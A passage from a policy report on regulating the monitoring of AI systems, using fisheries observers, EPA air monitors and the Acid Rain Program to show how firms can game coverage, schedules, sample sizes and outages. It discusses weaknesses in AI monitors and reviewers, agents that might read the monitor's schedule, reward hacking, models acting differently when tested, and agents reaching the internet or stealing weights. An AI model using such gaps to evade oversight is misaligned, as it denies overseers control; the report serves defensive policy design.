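Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. An agent that checks loan applications, for example, needs more attention than one that summarises meeting notes. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that firms now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

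The arithmetic supports tiers as long as the regulator knows where the harm is, but they can do badly if it is wrong. Suppose the invented firm spends all 10,000 examinations on agent sessions, but the 20 harmful sessions are ordinary conversations. It will never catch one. If it moves 1,000 examinations to the conversations, its chance of catching one on a given day is still under 2%, and the first catch takes about two months on average. People who want to misuse a system can also move to the class with the least monitoring.

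It is therefore better to vary how thoroughly the monitor examines each class than to leave some classes out. Classifiers that cost little to run make this possible. The levels below are illustrations for the firms in the earlier examples. In the EU, mandatory screening of public conversations would still face the legal objections to general monitoring.

| Use and purpose | Minimum examination | Longest delay |
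|---|---|---|
| Agents that can do serious damage | A strong monitor reads every session in full | Before irreversible actions, otherwise one hour |
| Public conversations, severe misuse | A cheap classifier screens every session and a stronger one judges what it flags | Before or during the reply |
| Public conversations, common errors | A random sample of 10,000 a day | One week |
| Hiring software, bias | 2,500 decisions per group, or all if there are fewer | One quarter, with an extra test after major updates |

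### Tiers by firm size

Small firms have a reasonable case for some relief. Computing costs grow with use, but even a firm with 2,000 agent sessions a day has to build a monitor and have someone available at night to respond to its alerts.

Lowering the percentage is the wrong way to ease the burden on small firms, though. A 1% sample of 2,000 sessions is only 20 sessions, and finding no problems in 20 proves almost nothing. A small firm needs to sample a higher percentage than a large one to learn the same amount, just as a small fishery does.

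When coverage depends on size, the smallest operators can go unmonitored, as happened in Alaska's fisheries. Babcock and colleagues describe an earlier system that placed observers on all trips by vessels over 124 feet and on 30% of trips by vessels between 60 and 124 feet. *Summary of Statistical Methods Used by Observer Programs* describes a later system in which boats under 40 feet had no observers, for logistical reasons. There was therefore no observer data to show whether these boats had a different bycatch problem.

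A ten-person company can run an agent on one of the most capable models, and that agent could do as much damage as one at a large firm, whereas a small fishing boat's size limits its catch. Agents with dangerous permissions should therefore have the same coverage minimum at every firm. Relief for small firms should come from things like less frequent reporting or more time to build a monitoring system. They could also use a monitor run by the company that hosts their model.

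### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A legal minimum may lead firms that already exceed it to monitor less. OpenAI reportedly monitors 99.9% of its internal coding, so under a 95% minimum it could leave 50 times as much unmonitored and still comply. Nobody can test this directly yet, but firms would have a clear incentive to cut back. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They also raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

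Having no binding minimum is also risky. A US fisheries council wanted 10% observer coverage, but in the final rule the government said only that it intended to maintain at least 5%. A federal court held in 2005 that a plan which "merely suggests a hoped-for result" did not satisfy the law. Oceana (2022) complained that coverage in a Pacific drift gillnet fishery fluctuated widely despite a 30% target.

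One remedy is to set the result that monitoring must achieve and calculate the coverage needed to achieve it. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2015) changed its rules for the north-eastern United States after an appeals court sent back its earlier approach to coverage levels. For marine mammals there, officials have used previous years' data to calculate how many fishing trips need an observer to keep the standard error of the bycatch estimate to 30% of the estimate. The required number of trips changes with conditions.

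An AI rule could similarly require a 95% chance of flagging at least one harmful agent session on a day with five of them. A firm with a recall of 0.8 would have to examine 56% of its agent sessions, and one with a recall of 0.6 would have to examine 75%. Such a rule rewards firms for improving their monitors, which a fixed percentage doesn't do. It also rewards them for exaggerating their recall, since a firm that claimed 0.95 would have to examine only 47% of its sessions.

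For this reason, a calculated figure should only raise the requirement above a fixed minimum, and a recall figure should count only if outsiders have tested it. The regulator could also publish each firm's actual coverage, so that customers and competitors notice when a firm drops from 99.9% to 95%. It should be careful about automatically raising the minimum to match the best performer, because a firm that expects this has a reason not to be the best.

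## Stopping firms from choosing when the monitor runs

Under a 95% minimum, the invented firm may leave 50,000 of its 1,000,000 daily sessions unexamined. The minimum was calculated on the assumption that those sessions are picked at random. If the firm picks them, it can leave out the worst 5% and still comply.

Air pollution regulators in the United States have long faced this problem. When a monitor runs on a public schedule, polluters can pollute less on the days it runs. When the organisation that would face the penalties also operates the monitor, it can switch the monitor off before a day when it expects high pollution.

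### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. Many of these monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to analyse. To save money, the EPA let many sites monitor only once every six days. In 1993 it estimated that this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published each year's monitoring dates on its website in advance.

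Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to find out what happened on the other five days. A NASA satellite measured how much sunlight particles in the air blocked across the country, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres, at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not a monitor on the ground was running. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, so a consistent difference between the two kinds of day almost certainly comes from the monitoring schedule.

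Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a small gap about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. Zou found no such drop around sites with daily monitors. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same six-day schedule but have no legal limit attached to their readings.

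The gap also disappeared where agencies closed a site that monitored every sixth day. Pollution there rose on the days that would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting pollution below its normal level on monitoring days rather than moving it to other days.

The gap varied widely around this average. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle readings for the previous month were above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the county's air had recently been clean. Counties with the largest gaps tended to have broken the limits before and to have more wood-product manufacturing and mining. Wood-product plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can probably shift a day's production fairly easily, while a coal power station that runs around the clock can't. These are correlations between counties, and they don't show that any particular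 plant shifted its production.

Local governments may have coordinated the cutbacks. The limits apply to a whole county, so one factory gains little by cutting back alone, and factories don't usually see last month's readings. Local governments have the readings and the forecasts, and they face penalties if the county exceeds the limits. Zou therefore looked at 6,232 public warnings in which local agencies asked residents to drive less and save energy. Agencies were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day.

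That amounts to about 100 extra warnings in ten years, far too few to explain the national gap. But it suggests that some local governments timed warnings, which they controlled, to fit the schedule. They may also have telephoned factories, but that is a guess.

### A second look at the schedule

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later ran its own analysis using modelled pollution data for 2014 to 2020 (*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, 2025). Around sites that run every third day, pollution was about 9% higher on average when the monitors were off. The result for sites that run every sixth day was inconclusive.

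This is nearly the reverse of Zou's result. He found a clear gap at six-day sites and no significant one at three-day sites overall, although he detected one at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. The years and the pollution data differ, which may explain some of the conflict.

Zou's design is also stronger than the inspectors'. They did not adjust their national estimate for season, weather or location, and they did not exclude wildfires. Their pollution model relied partly on readings from ground monitors, so it was less independent of the monitoring network than a satellite is. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the inspectors' findings, but did not share those analyses with them.

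The inspectors' site-by-site results are probably more useful than their averages. Of 423 sites with intermittent monitoring, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when the monitor was off, and 17 when it was on. By chance alone, the two numbers should be about equal. The inspectors cautioned that the results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site, but a regulator can still use them to decide where to look first.

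The EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024 and now gives it only to agencies and others who need it. This makes it harder for a factory to plan around the monitor, but not for local governments, which still know the dates.

Keeping the monitoring calendar secret also doesn't help if polluters can see the monitor's readings as they come in. The inspectors describe a company in Texas that received data from a state monitor every five minutes. According to a media report, the company used the data to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after an allegation of the same behaviour.

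### Who could exploit an AI monitor's schedule

An AI developer runs its own monitor, so it knows the schedule. It could test its hiring software for bias in the first week of each quarter and release a riskier version in the second week. Users may also discover that nobody checks at weekends. An AI agent with access to the developer's code might be able to read the schedule directly.

A firm can't choose when the monitor runs if the monitor examines everything. Air regulators are moving this way as the equipment improves. Continuous particle monitors now cost about $22,500 a year to run, compared with about $41,000 for filter-based ones, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, and the share of sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. For AI, a classifier that costs little to run can screen every session, so a rule should not let firms monitor on a schedule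 where they can afford full screening.

Some examinations, including bias tests and human reviews, will still use samples. A firm that can't avoid these audits may still be able to act dishonestly outside them.

### Twelve rounds of audits

Burnat and Davidson simulated this situation. A firm reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. The figure is a share between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a content filter, and its true value drifts a little from round to round. The auditor checks some of the rounds, learns the true value, and flags the report if the difference between the two figures is too large to be due to chance.

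The firm could misreport in five ways. The table shows the average result of each over 30 runs against an auditor who checked every third round.

| What the firm does | Rounds before the auditor flags it |
|---|---|
| Reports the value from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Adds five percentage points every time | 2.0 |
| Makes five estimates and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Adds five points and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 | Never |
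| Adds five points, but only in rounds without an audit | Never |

(Runs in which the auditor never flagged the firm count as 12, which raises the first average.)

Burnat and Davidson also tried other audit policies. One auditor checked a single round, and another checked four rounds chosen at random but announced the dates. A third checked every third round and also flagged any sample below 500. The last started with two scheduled audits and switched to auditing every round after finding a gap of more than four points.

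None of these policies caught a firm that knew the dates and misreported only between them. Choosing the dates at random did not help once the auditor had announced them. Escalating on suspicion did not help either, because the firm reported honestly on the two scheduled dates and so never raised suspicion.

The result changed when the auditor kept the random dates private. Burnat and Davidson tested two strategies for a firm that didn't know the dates. In one, the firm added five points every time. In the other, it guessed the schedule and reported honestly on the guessed dates. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first three rounds.

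That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the set-up nearly guarantees it. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12. A firm that is honest only in the four rounds it expects to be audited escapes only if all four guesses are right, so its chance of escaping is 1 in 495. With a single private audit in 12 rounds, a firm that misreported once would escape 11 times out of 12. Secrecy puts every round at risk of an audit, but the auditor still has to audit often enough for that risk to matter.

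The simulation has other limits, most of which Burnat and Davidson state. Its data are synthetic, so it provides no evidence that any real firm behaves this way. Nobody gains or loses anything in it, so it can't show which strategy a firm would prefer or whether fear of penalties would keep firms honest. The auditor always learns the exact truth when it checks, which no real auditor does. The simulation is best used to check the logic of an audit rule before anyone relies on the rule.

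### Hiding an error in a small sample

The firm that cut its sample escaped for a different reason. The auditor has to allow for chance, and small samples vary more. For a reported share *p* and a sample of *n*, the auditor in the simulation accepts any difference up to

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If *p* is 0.5, this allows 3.1 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and 9.8 points with a sample of 100. A report that is off by five points would therefore fail with the larger sample but pass with the smaller one. Auditing more often with the smaller sample doesn't help, because the report passes every time.

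With a minimum sample of 500 cases, the first audit exposed this strategy. The auditor did not need to detect the misstatement, because the sample was smaller than the rule allowed. The margin of error at 500 cases is still 4.4 points, so a firm that reports exactly 500 could overstate its figure by four points and pass. The regulator should therefore base the minimum on the smallest error it wants to detect.

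Burnat and Davidson point out that a floor also flags honest firms with few cases. A hiring platform might have only 300 applicants from some group in a quarter. The sample should then include every case, as with other small groups, and the firm should use the server records to show that there were no more.

### Drawing the sample in private

A random draw is harder to arrange for air monitors than for software. Zou notes that technicians need to know when to visit, so someone local must have the dates in advance, and polluters may then learn them. An AI monitor can examine yesterday's sessions from stored records, so nobody needs to know which sessions will be checked until they are over.

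A rule could require the following procedure for each day:

1. The regulator picks a secret random number. It gives the firm a code computed from that number, which doesn't reveal the number but will later prove that the regulator did not change it.
2. The firm gives every session a number as it begins.
3. At the end of the day, the firm sends the regulator a similar code computed from its complete list of sessions and their records. It can no longer add, drop or edit a session without changing the code.
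4. The regulator reveals its secret number.
5. A published formula combines the secret number with each session's number and selects, for example, 1% of them.
6. The firm runs its monitor on the selected sessions. Anyone with the list can repeat the calculation and confirm the selection.

Neither the firm nor the regulator can control which sessions are drawn, because the firm fixes its list before it learns the regulator's number, and the regulator fixes that number before the sessions take place. Employees can't leak the selection in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

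The procedure requires the firm to keep complete records of all sessions for at least a day, even though it examines only 1% of them. The firm can't keep these records for customers with zero data retention, so their sessions need live screening. The procedure also happens too late to stop an agent from doing damage, and it doesn't prove that the stored records are accurate.

It suits bias tests much better. After the quarter ends, the provider would draw 2,500 decisions per group from the whole quarter, instead of testing the decisions from an announced week. The provider would then have to be fair for all three months to look fair in the test.

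### The monitor on the firehouse roof

In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed two of three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A fine-particle monitor on the roof of a nearby Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing during the jams. It was out of action for 13 days, its longest gap in the decade since it was installed. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the outage did begin three days before the lanes closed.

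Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, used this monitor to develop a test for convenient outages. They used public pollution alerts to identify when local officials expected bad air. Jersey City had 21 separate alerts between 2007 and 2014. For each alert, they compared how often the monitor produced data in the surrounding week with how often it did so at times further from the alert.

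The monitor normally recorded data on 88% of scheduled days. That share fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by nearly 29 around the alert day itself. To check whether this could be luck, the study assigned the 21 alerts to random dates and repeated the comparison 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random versions produced a change as large as the real one.

The same test, run on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, flagged about 12% of them at a threshold that chance alone would cross 5% of the time. Some of these are probably false alarms, but there are too many for all of them to be. Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors, including Phoenix, where the test flagged 23 out of 86. Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors, but very few were flagged. Within the same state, monitors in counties that were breaking the air pollution limits were 64% more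 likely to be flagged.

Mu and colleagues also used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to estimate the missing fine-particle readings. At the flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have exceeded the level of the annual limit, and the air was dirtier on missing days than on recorded ones. At the unflagged monitors, missing and recorded days looked the same.

EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that local agencies may take a monitor offline for maintenance just before a pollution episode so that it works well during the episode. This is possible, but it fits poorly with data being missing most often on the alert day and the day before. The test can't show what anyone intended. Whatever the reason, readings that go missing on bad days make the air look cleaner in the record than it was.

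### Why nobody noticed

Under the air rules, such gaps have little consequence. An agency usually has to produce only 75% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA generally leaves the missing days out when it calculates an average, which treats them as typical.

Auditors review very little of the data. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, for example, the EPA reviewed about 20 data points in detail, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. The inspectors estimate that the agency files about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone in the three years such an audit covers, including nearly 3,000 codes that explain a missing value. They found no improper use of these codes, but a review of 20 data points would be unlikely to reveal any.

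In their figures for daily monitors, which have no scheduled days off, pollution around the sites was about 4% higher on average when the monitors were offline. But only 22 of 609 daily sites had significantly worse air when the monitor was off, and 24 had significantly worse air when it was on, so outages don't generally appear to be timed to miss high pollution. An unpublished EPA analysis from 2022 similarly found that high pollution did not make missing data more likely across the whole network, although 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites had more missing values on high-pollution days.

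An AI regulator could apply Mu and colleagues' test to a firm's coverage figures. It would need a list of days when the firm had reason to expect trouble, for example because the firm released a new model, it started a large training run, or someone published a new way to get around safeguards. Suppose the invented firm released 12 new versions in a year, and its monitor examined 96% of agent sessions on those days and 99.5% on all others. The regulator would pick 12 random days, calculate their average coverage, and repeat this 5,000 times. If only 50 of the random sets had average coverage of 96% or less, the chance of getting coverage that low by luck would be about 1%.

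The firm may have a good explanation, since new releases attract traffic that can overload a monitor. In that case, it would need more monitoring capacity on release days. The regulator would have found a gap at an especially bad time without having to accuse anyone of creating it.

### What a missing record should cost

Mu and colleagues also set out the incentives in a simple model. An organisation monitors itself, knows which days break the rules, and decides which days to report. It reports its good days first. It will report everything only if

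cost of one more missing record ≥ cost of producing the record + penalty for the violation it would reveal.

The air rules don't penalize missing days until more than a quarter of the readings are missing, so up to that point, leaving out a bad day is always advantageous.

A coverage minimum for AI has the same weakness, because missing sessions within the 5% that a firm may leave unexamined do not count against it. A regulator can raise the minimum to shrink this allowance. It can also make missing sessions count against the firm through a substitution rule, which fills in missing records with unfavourable values.

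### The Acid Rain Program's substitution rule

The Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide from US power plants. Plants measure their emissions continuously and must hold a tradable allowance for every ton they emit. If a monitor fails, 40 CFR 75.33 requires the plant to fill in substitute values for the missing hours rather than report zero or leave them out. These values get higher as the monitor's reliability record gets worse.

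The rule is based on the length of the gap and the monitor's availability. Availability is the share of the plant's operating hours, over roughly the past year of operation, for which the monitor produced valid data. The table gives the standard tiers for sulphur dioxide concentration. The last column applies them to a hypothetical plant with a 30-hour gap, where the readings just before and after the gap average 400 parts per million.

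| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Value for the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 520 |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 560 |
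| 80% to under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same | 700 |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | Same | 1,200 |

The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the hours stay at or below. A reliable plant with a short fault therefore pays about what it would have paid anyway. A plant whose monitor is often down has to buy allowances as if its emissions in every missing hour were among its highest. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone switched the monitor off, and the plant has a financial reason to repair it quickly. A drafter copying the thresholds should check them against the current regulation, which has separate provisions for other pollutants and new monitors.

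Mu and colleagues report that the program has a near-perfect compliance record and that people attribute this partly to the harsh substitutes. Continuous measurement and a clear price for each ton probably helped too, and nobody has run the program without the substitutes for comparison.

Ordinary air monitoring has a milder version of the rule. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the EPA can use the highest reported values to fill gaps at some sites with too little data.

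### Filling the gaps in AI monitoring

Suppose the invented firm examines 950,000 of its 1,000,000 sessions and finds 95 harmful ones, a rate of 0.01%. It has no results for the other 50,000. If it fills the gap at the average rate, it adds

50,000 × 0.0001 = 5,

and reports 100 harmful sessions. This assumes that the gap was no worse than the rest of the day, which is exactly what a regulator should doubt.

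Now suppose that in the firm's worst hour of the past month, 0.1% of sessions were harmful. If the rule requires that rate for missing sessions, the firm adds

50,000 × 0.001 = 50,

and reports 145. The missing 5% of sessions now accounts for about a third of the total, so the firm has a strong reason to close the gap.

The firm should report the 95 it found separately from the 50 the rule added. Its coverage remains 95%, because a substituted value does not count as an examination. If it did, a firm could raise its coverage by filling in numbers and would have no reason to run the monitor.

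As in the Acid Rain Program, the rate assumed for gaps could depend on a firm's record. Firms with at least 99% coverage over the past year might use their average rate for gaps under an hour, and other firms would use their worst hour. For classes with few sessions, the worst day would be a steadier basis than the worst hour. The firm has about 417 agent sessions an hour, so a single harmful one produces an hourly rate of 0.24%, and the worst hour would mostly reflect bad luck.

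### Where the comparison with pollution fails

A power plant's monitor measures sulphur dioxide fairly directly, but an AI monitor counts only the harm it detects. A firm with a poor monitor therefore has a low worst-hour rate, which gives it a low substitute rate for gaps in its monitoring. If the monitor found nothing, every gap would be filled with zero, so the regulator has to set a minimum rate that applies regardless of what the firm has found. There is no obvious figure to use. Engineers can estimate the most sulphur dioxide a plant could emit from its fuel, but the equivalent maximum for 50,000 AI sessions is that all of them are harmful, which is absurd as a default.

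The worst-hour rate can also be too low. If the firm switched off its monitor during an attack with 200 harmful sessions, it would report 145 harmful sessions instead of 295. Selective deletion is an even bigger problem. A firm that deletes a session it knows to be harmful lowers its count by one and adds back only 0.001. Using the worst-hour rate for missing sessions discourages outages that affect thousands of ordinary sessions, but it hardly discourages a firm from losing a single record. In high-risk classes, the firm should have to recover or explain each missing session individually.

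The rule must also attach a consequence to the filled-in total, such as a review when the total passes a set limit. A power plant has to give up an allowance for every extra ton it emits, but an AI developer faces no consequence for an extra 50 harmful sessions unless the rule creates one.

The most serious problem is that totals are the wrong measure for rare, severe events. One ton of sulphur dioxide does much the same damage as another, so an estimate of the total is nearly as good as a measurement. But suppose one session in 100 million gives someone working help with a biological weapon. The substitute value for 50,000 missing sessions would be 0.0005 of such a session, or 0.05 at 100 times the rate. The firm cannot tell from either number whether the event happened, who was responsible, or what to do next.

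For this kind of harm, a gap in monitoring needs a practical response instead of a statistical one. Air agencies can't go back and sample the air that passed a broken monitor, but an AI developer may still have the sessions its monitor missed in storage. The rule should require the firm to examine stored sessions as soon as the monitor works again. These sessions would still count as late in the coverage figure, but their real results would replace the substitutes.

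Reviewing a session late doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a customer's backups. If the monitor for a high-risk class stops, the firm should switch to a backup monitor, and if that fails too, it should block the agents from taking irreversible actions until one of the monitors is running again. In a 50-minute outage, this would affect about 350 of the invented firm's agent sessions. Most could keep reading files and drafting changes. The interruption would hurt some customers, and stopping an agent halfway through a repair can be dangerous, so the firm has to decide in advance which actions an agent may finish.

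Maintenance should rarely excuse a gap in monitoring. A technician may have to switch off an air monitor to clean it, but a developer can usually keep the old version of its monitoring software running until the new one has taken over. Before any planned outage, the developer should have to record the reason, the expected length and the name of the manager who approved it.

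## Checking that the monitor detects anything

If a monitor runs on every session but misses all the harm, the firm's coverage is still 100%, because the sample definition counts a stored result of "no harm found" as an examination.

Firms don't have to intend this. A few small savings, each with a reasonable excuse, can be enough.

### How detection falls while coverage stays full

| Change | Effect on detection | What it looks like in the data |
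|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model does the monitoring | It misses cases that take judgement | Cost per session falls, and the old and new monitors disagree about the same stored sessions |
| A higher alarm threshold | It loses the less obvious cases | Flags drop overnight, and reviewers confirm a larger share of them |
| A shorter excerpt to read | It misses whatever happens outside the excerpt | The monitor reads fewer tokens than the session contains, and few flags come from late in long sessions |
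| A stricter filter after the monitor | It discards correct flags | The monitor raises as many flags as before, but fewer reach reviewers |
| Too few reviewers | Correct flags wait, or staff close them unread | The oldest open flag gets older, or the time spent on each flag drops to seconds |

Raising the threshold can look like an improvement even when the monitor catches less. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the invented firm's daily flags from 516, of which 16 are correct, to 240, of which 12 are correct. Reviewers now confirm 5% of flags instead of 3%, but the monitor misses four sessions a day that it used to catch, and these don't appear in any report.

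Detection also depends on what the monitor reads. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to an agent's written reasoning raised monitors' average catch rates from 52% to 80%.

None of these patterns proves that detection got worse, since flags also drop when a wave of abuse ends or a safer model comes out. A regulator can better judge the cause of a drop if it sees weekly flag counts next to the firm's record of changes to its monitor.

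A class with no flags deserves immediate attention. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless sessions, a class with 10,000 sessions a day should produce about five false alarms daily. The chance of a day with none is under 1%, so two in a row almost certainly mean something is broken. The logging fault on Anthropic's contractor chats lasted eleven months, and The Next Web notes that nobody could find the flagged traffic without going back to the raw transcripts. An alert for classes with traffic but no flags would probably have exposed the fault within days.

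### Effective coverage

Effective coverage is the share of harmful cases that the firm examines, flags, passes to a person and escalates. Like the longer chain from record to response, it is the product of the shares that get through each step. Suppose a firm examines 99.9% of harmful cases, its monitor flags 80% of those, half of the flags reach a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see:

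0.999 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36.

If staff act on everything that reviewers escalate, the firm acts on about 36% of harmful cases. With 20 harmful sessions a day, it acts on about seven and leaves about 13 unaddressed, even though its coverage is 99.9%.

Raising coverage to 100% would catch one more harmful session about every 140 days, while getting 75% of flags to a person instead of 50% would catch between three and four more every day.

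The multiplication is only as accurate as its inputs, which often come from different tests on different kinds of case. It is safer to send known harmful cases through the whole process and count how many are caught. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure of this kind: the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the example, that share would be 64%.

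### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI studied how AI companies check their offline monitoring of internal agents and concluded that outsiders can't tell from published information whether the monitoring works. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks.

Charnock and colleagues put Anthropic's published catch rate at above 80%. That rate measures only the flagging step, so effective coverage could be anywhere from almost zero to around 80%.

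Anthropic itself may not know how much its full monitoring system detects. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates filters without checking the effect on recall. Even a careful reader can mistake a test of one stage for a test of the whole system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) was corrected three days after its date to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

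OpenAI's evidence is that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but GovAI objects that this says little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring process sends to human review
3. report the share of those that reviewers then escalate
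4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for, because the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

These would fix most of the problem. The firm in the example would report 99.9%, 40% and 90% for the first three figures, which multiply to give effective coverage. A drafter should also ask for the number of false alarms and the number of synthetic attacks in each test, since a 40% detection rate based on ten attacks is too imprecise to rely on. GovAI wrote the list for internal agents, but it would suit customers' agents just as well.

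### Reviewers as the weak point

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, and automated filters handle the rest. This could work well if the filters nearly always picked the 50 that most needed review. But if 200 of the flagged transcripts were harmful, people would see at most a quarter of them.

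The limit matters most during an incident. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a burst of 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

Reviewers can also wrongly clear a flagged case. At Anthropic, AI systems filter and summarise transcripts before reviewers see them, so a summary could mislead the reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The trial concerned research decisions, so it gives no error rate for safety reviewers, but it is a good reason to measure one. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review cases flagged by AI monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

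### Seeded tests

A seeded test puts a made-up harmful record into the monitoring stream to see whether anyone catches it. Regulators in other fields require something similar. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories in the United States must process test samples alongside samples from real patients or face sanctions. The regulator withholds the known results of the test samples from the laboratories.

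For an AI developer, a test could work like this:

1. Someone outside the monitoring team writes the harmful records and keeps a sealed list of them.
2. The firm's servers mix them in with real sessions before the system sorts sessions into classes or draws a sample, so the test also detects gaps in coverage.
3. The records pass through the monitor, the filters and the reviewers under normal staffing.
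4. If a reviewer escalates one, the keeper of the list steps in before anyone suspends an account or calls the police.
5. At the end of the month, the keeper counts how many records were lost at each step and removes them all from the firm's other figures.

The firm's own engineers know best what its agents could do, but they also know what the monitor looks for, and their employer benefits from easy test cases. Outside assessors have less reason to choose easy cases but need access to realistic records. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested two AI monitors that review coding agents' actions, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. It planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts and measured what the monitors missed.

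AI models can also write the test cases. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 made-up transcripts of agents doing things like stealing model weights or sabotaging research. One model wrote each transcript from a scenario, a second judged whether it looked real, and the process repeated until the transcript passed. The rewriting added the small errors and recoveries found in real work. The study tested how models continue the transcripts, not whether monitors catch them, but the method would suit both. Its weakness is that a model judges what looks realistic, and a monitor built on a related model may detect such cases unusually easily.

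### How many cases a test needs

The table shows what a firm learns when it catches 80% of its seeded cases.

| Seeded cases | Caught | Plausible range for true recall (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

About 250 cases for each class of use therefore give a usable estimate. If 40% of them reach reviewers over a month, that adds about five cases each working day, a small increase for a team handling 240 flags a day.

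The cases have to be truly different. Suppose a firm writes ten scenarios and makes 25 versions of each, and its monitor catches either all versions of a scenario or none. The firm has in effect tested ten cases. If the monitor catches eight, its true recall could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The set should vary in the type of harm, the session's length and language, where in the session the harm occurs and how obvious it is.

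Smaller tests are enough to check a change, because the firm can run the old and new versions on the same cases. If a new filter drops 30 cases that the old one kept and keeps only five that the old one dropped, the difference is too lopsided to be luck. A firm could run this comparison before every filter update.

Test cases become less secret with use, because engineers who see which ones the monitor missed will fix those misses. That is good for safety, but recall measured on the old cases will then be higher than the monitor's true recall. Whoever keeps the test set should replace some of the cases each quarter, hold back some that nobody has used, and tell the monitoring team about individual misses only after retiring those cases. Seeded sessions also need ordinary account histories, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

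### Why recall on made-up cases may not carry over

People write tests for harms they have thought of. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of model training reliably detected around 90% of *known* reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model credit without doing the task properly. The figure doesn't measure how well the monitoring detects tricks that nobody has identified.

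Made-up cases may also be more obvious than real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of obvious cases and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the test cases are obvious, measured recall is 84%. If only 25% of real cases are obvious, true recall is 54%. Firms should report recall for each type of case and level of difficulty so that readers can estimate overall recall for the mix they expect in real use.

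Pistillo and colleagues add that tests probably overstate detection because both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Monitors can also be fooled, which a test built from simple cases won't measure.

Some harm is visible only across multiple records. Anthropic gives the example of click farms, where each interaction looks harmless and only the pattern is a problem. A classifier could score perfectly on individual seeded sessions and still miss every click farm. Testing whether a monitor detects such patterns requires seeding a whole campaign across many sessions and perhaps several accounts.

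### Checking against what people reported

OpenAI's check against employees' reports has real advantages. The cases are genuine, they cost nothing to write, and nobody can accuse the firm of making them easy. The implied estimate is

recall ≈ reported cases that the monitor also flagged / all reported cases.

Estimating the monitor's recall from the cases people notice is accurate only if those cases are no easier for the monitor than the rest. Suppose 30 of 100 harmful sessions are obvious and 70 are subtle. The monitor flags all 30 obvious sessions and 14 of the subtle ones, while employees report only ten sessions, all of them obvious. The monitor has flagged all ten reported sessions, but its recall is 44%.

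Reports from the public miss more, because a scam victim may complain but a user who got help with a weapon won't.

There may also be very few known cases. After Anthropic widened its scan for models that had reached the internet during tests, the scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. That is reassuring, but a scan with a recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time.

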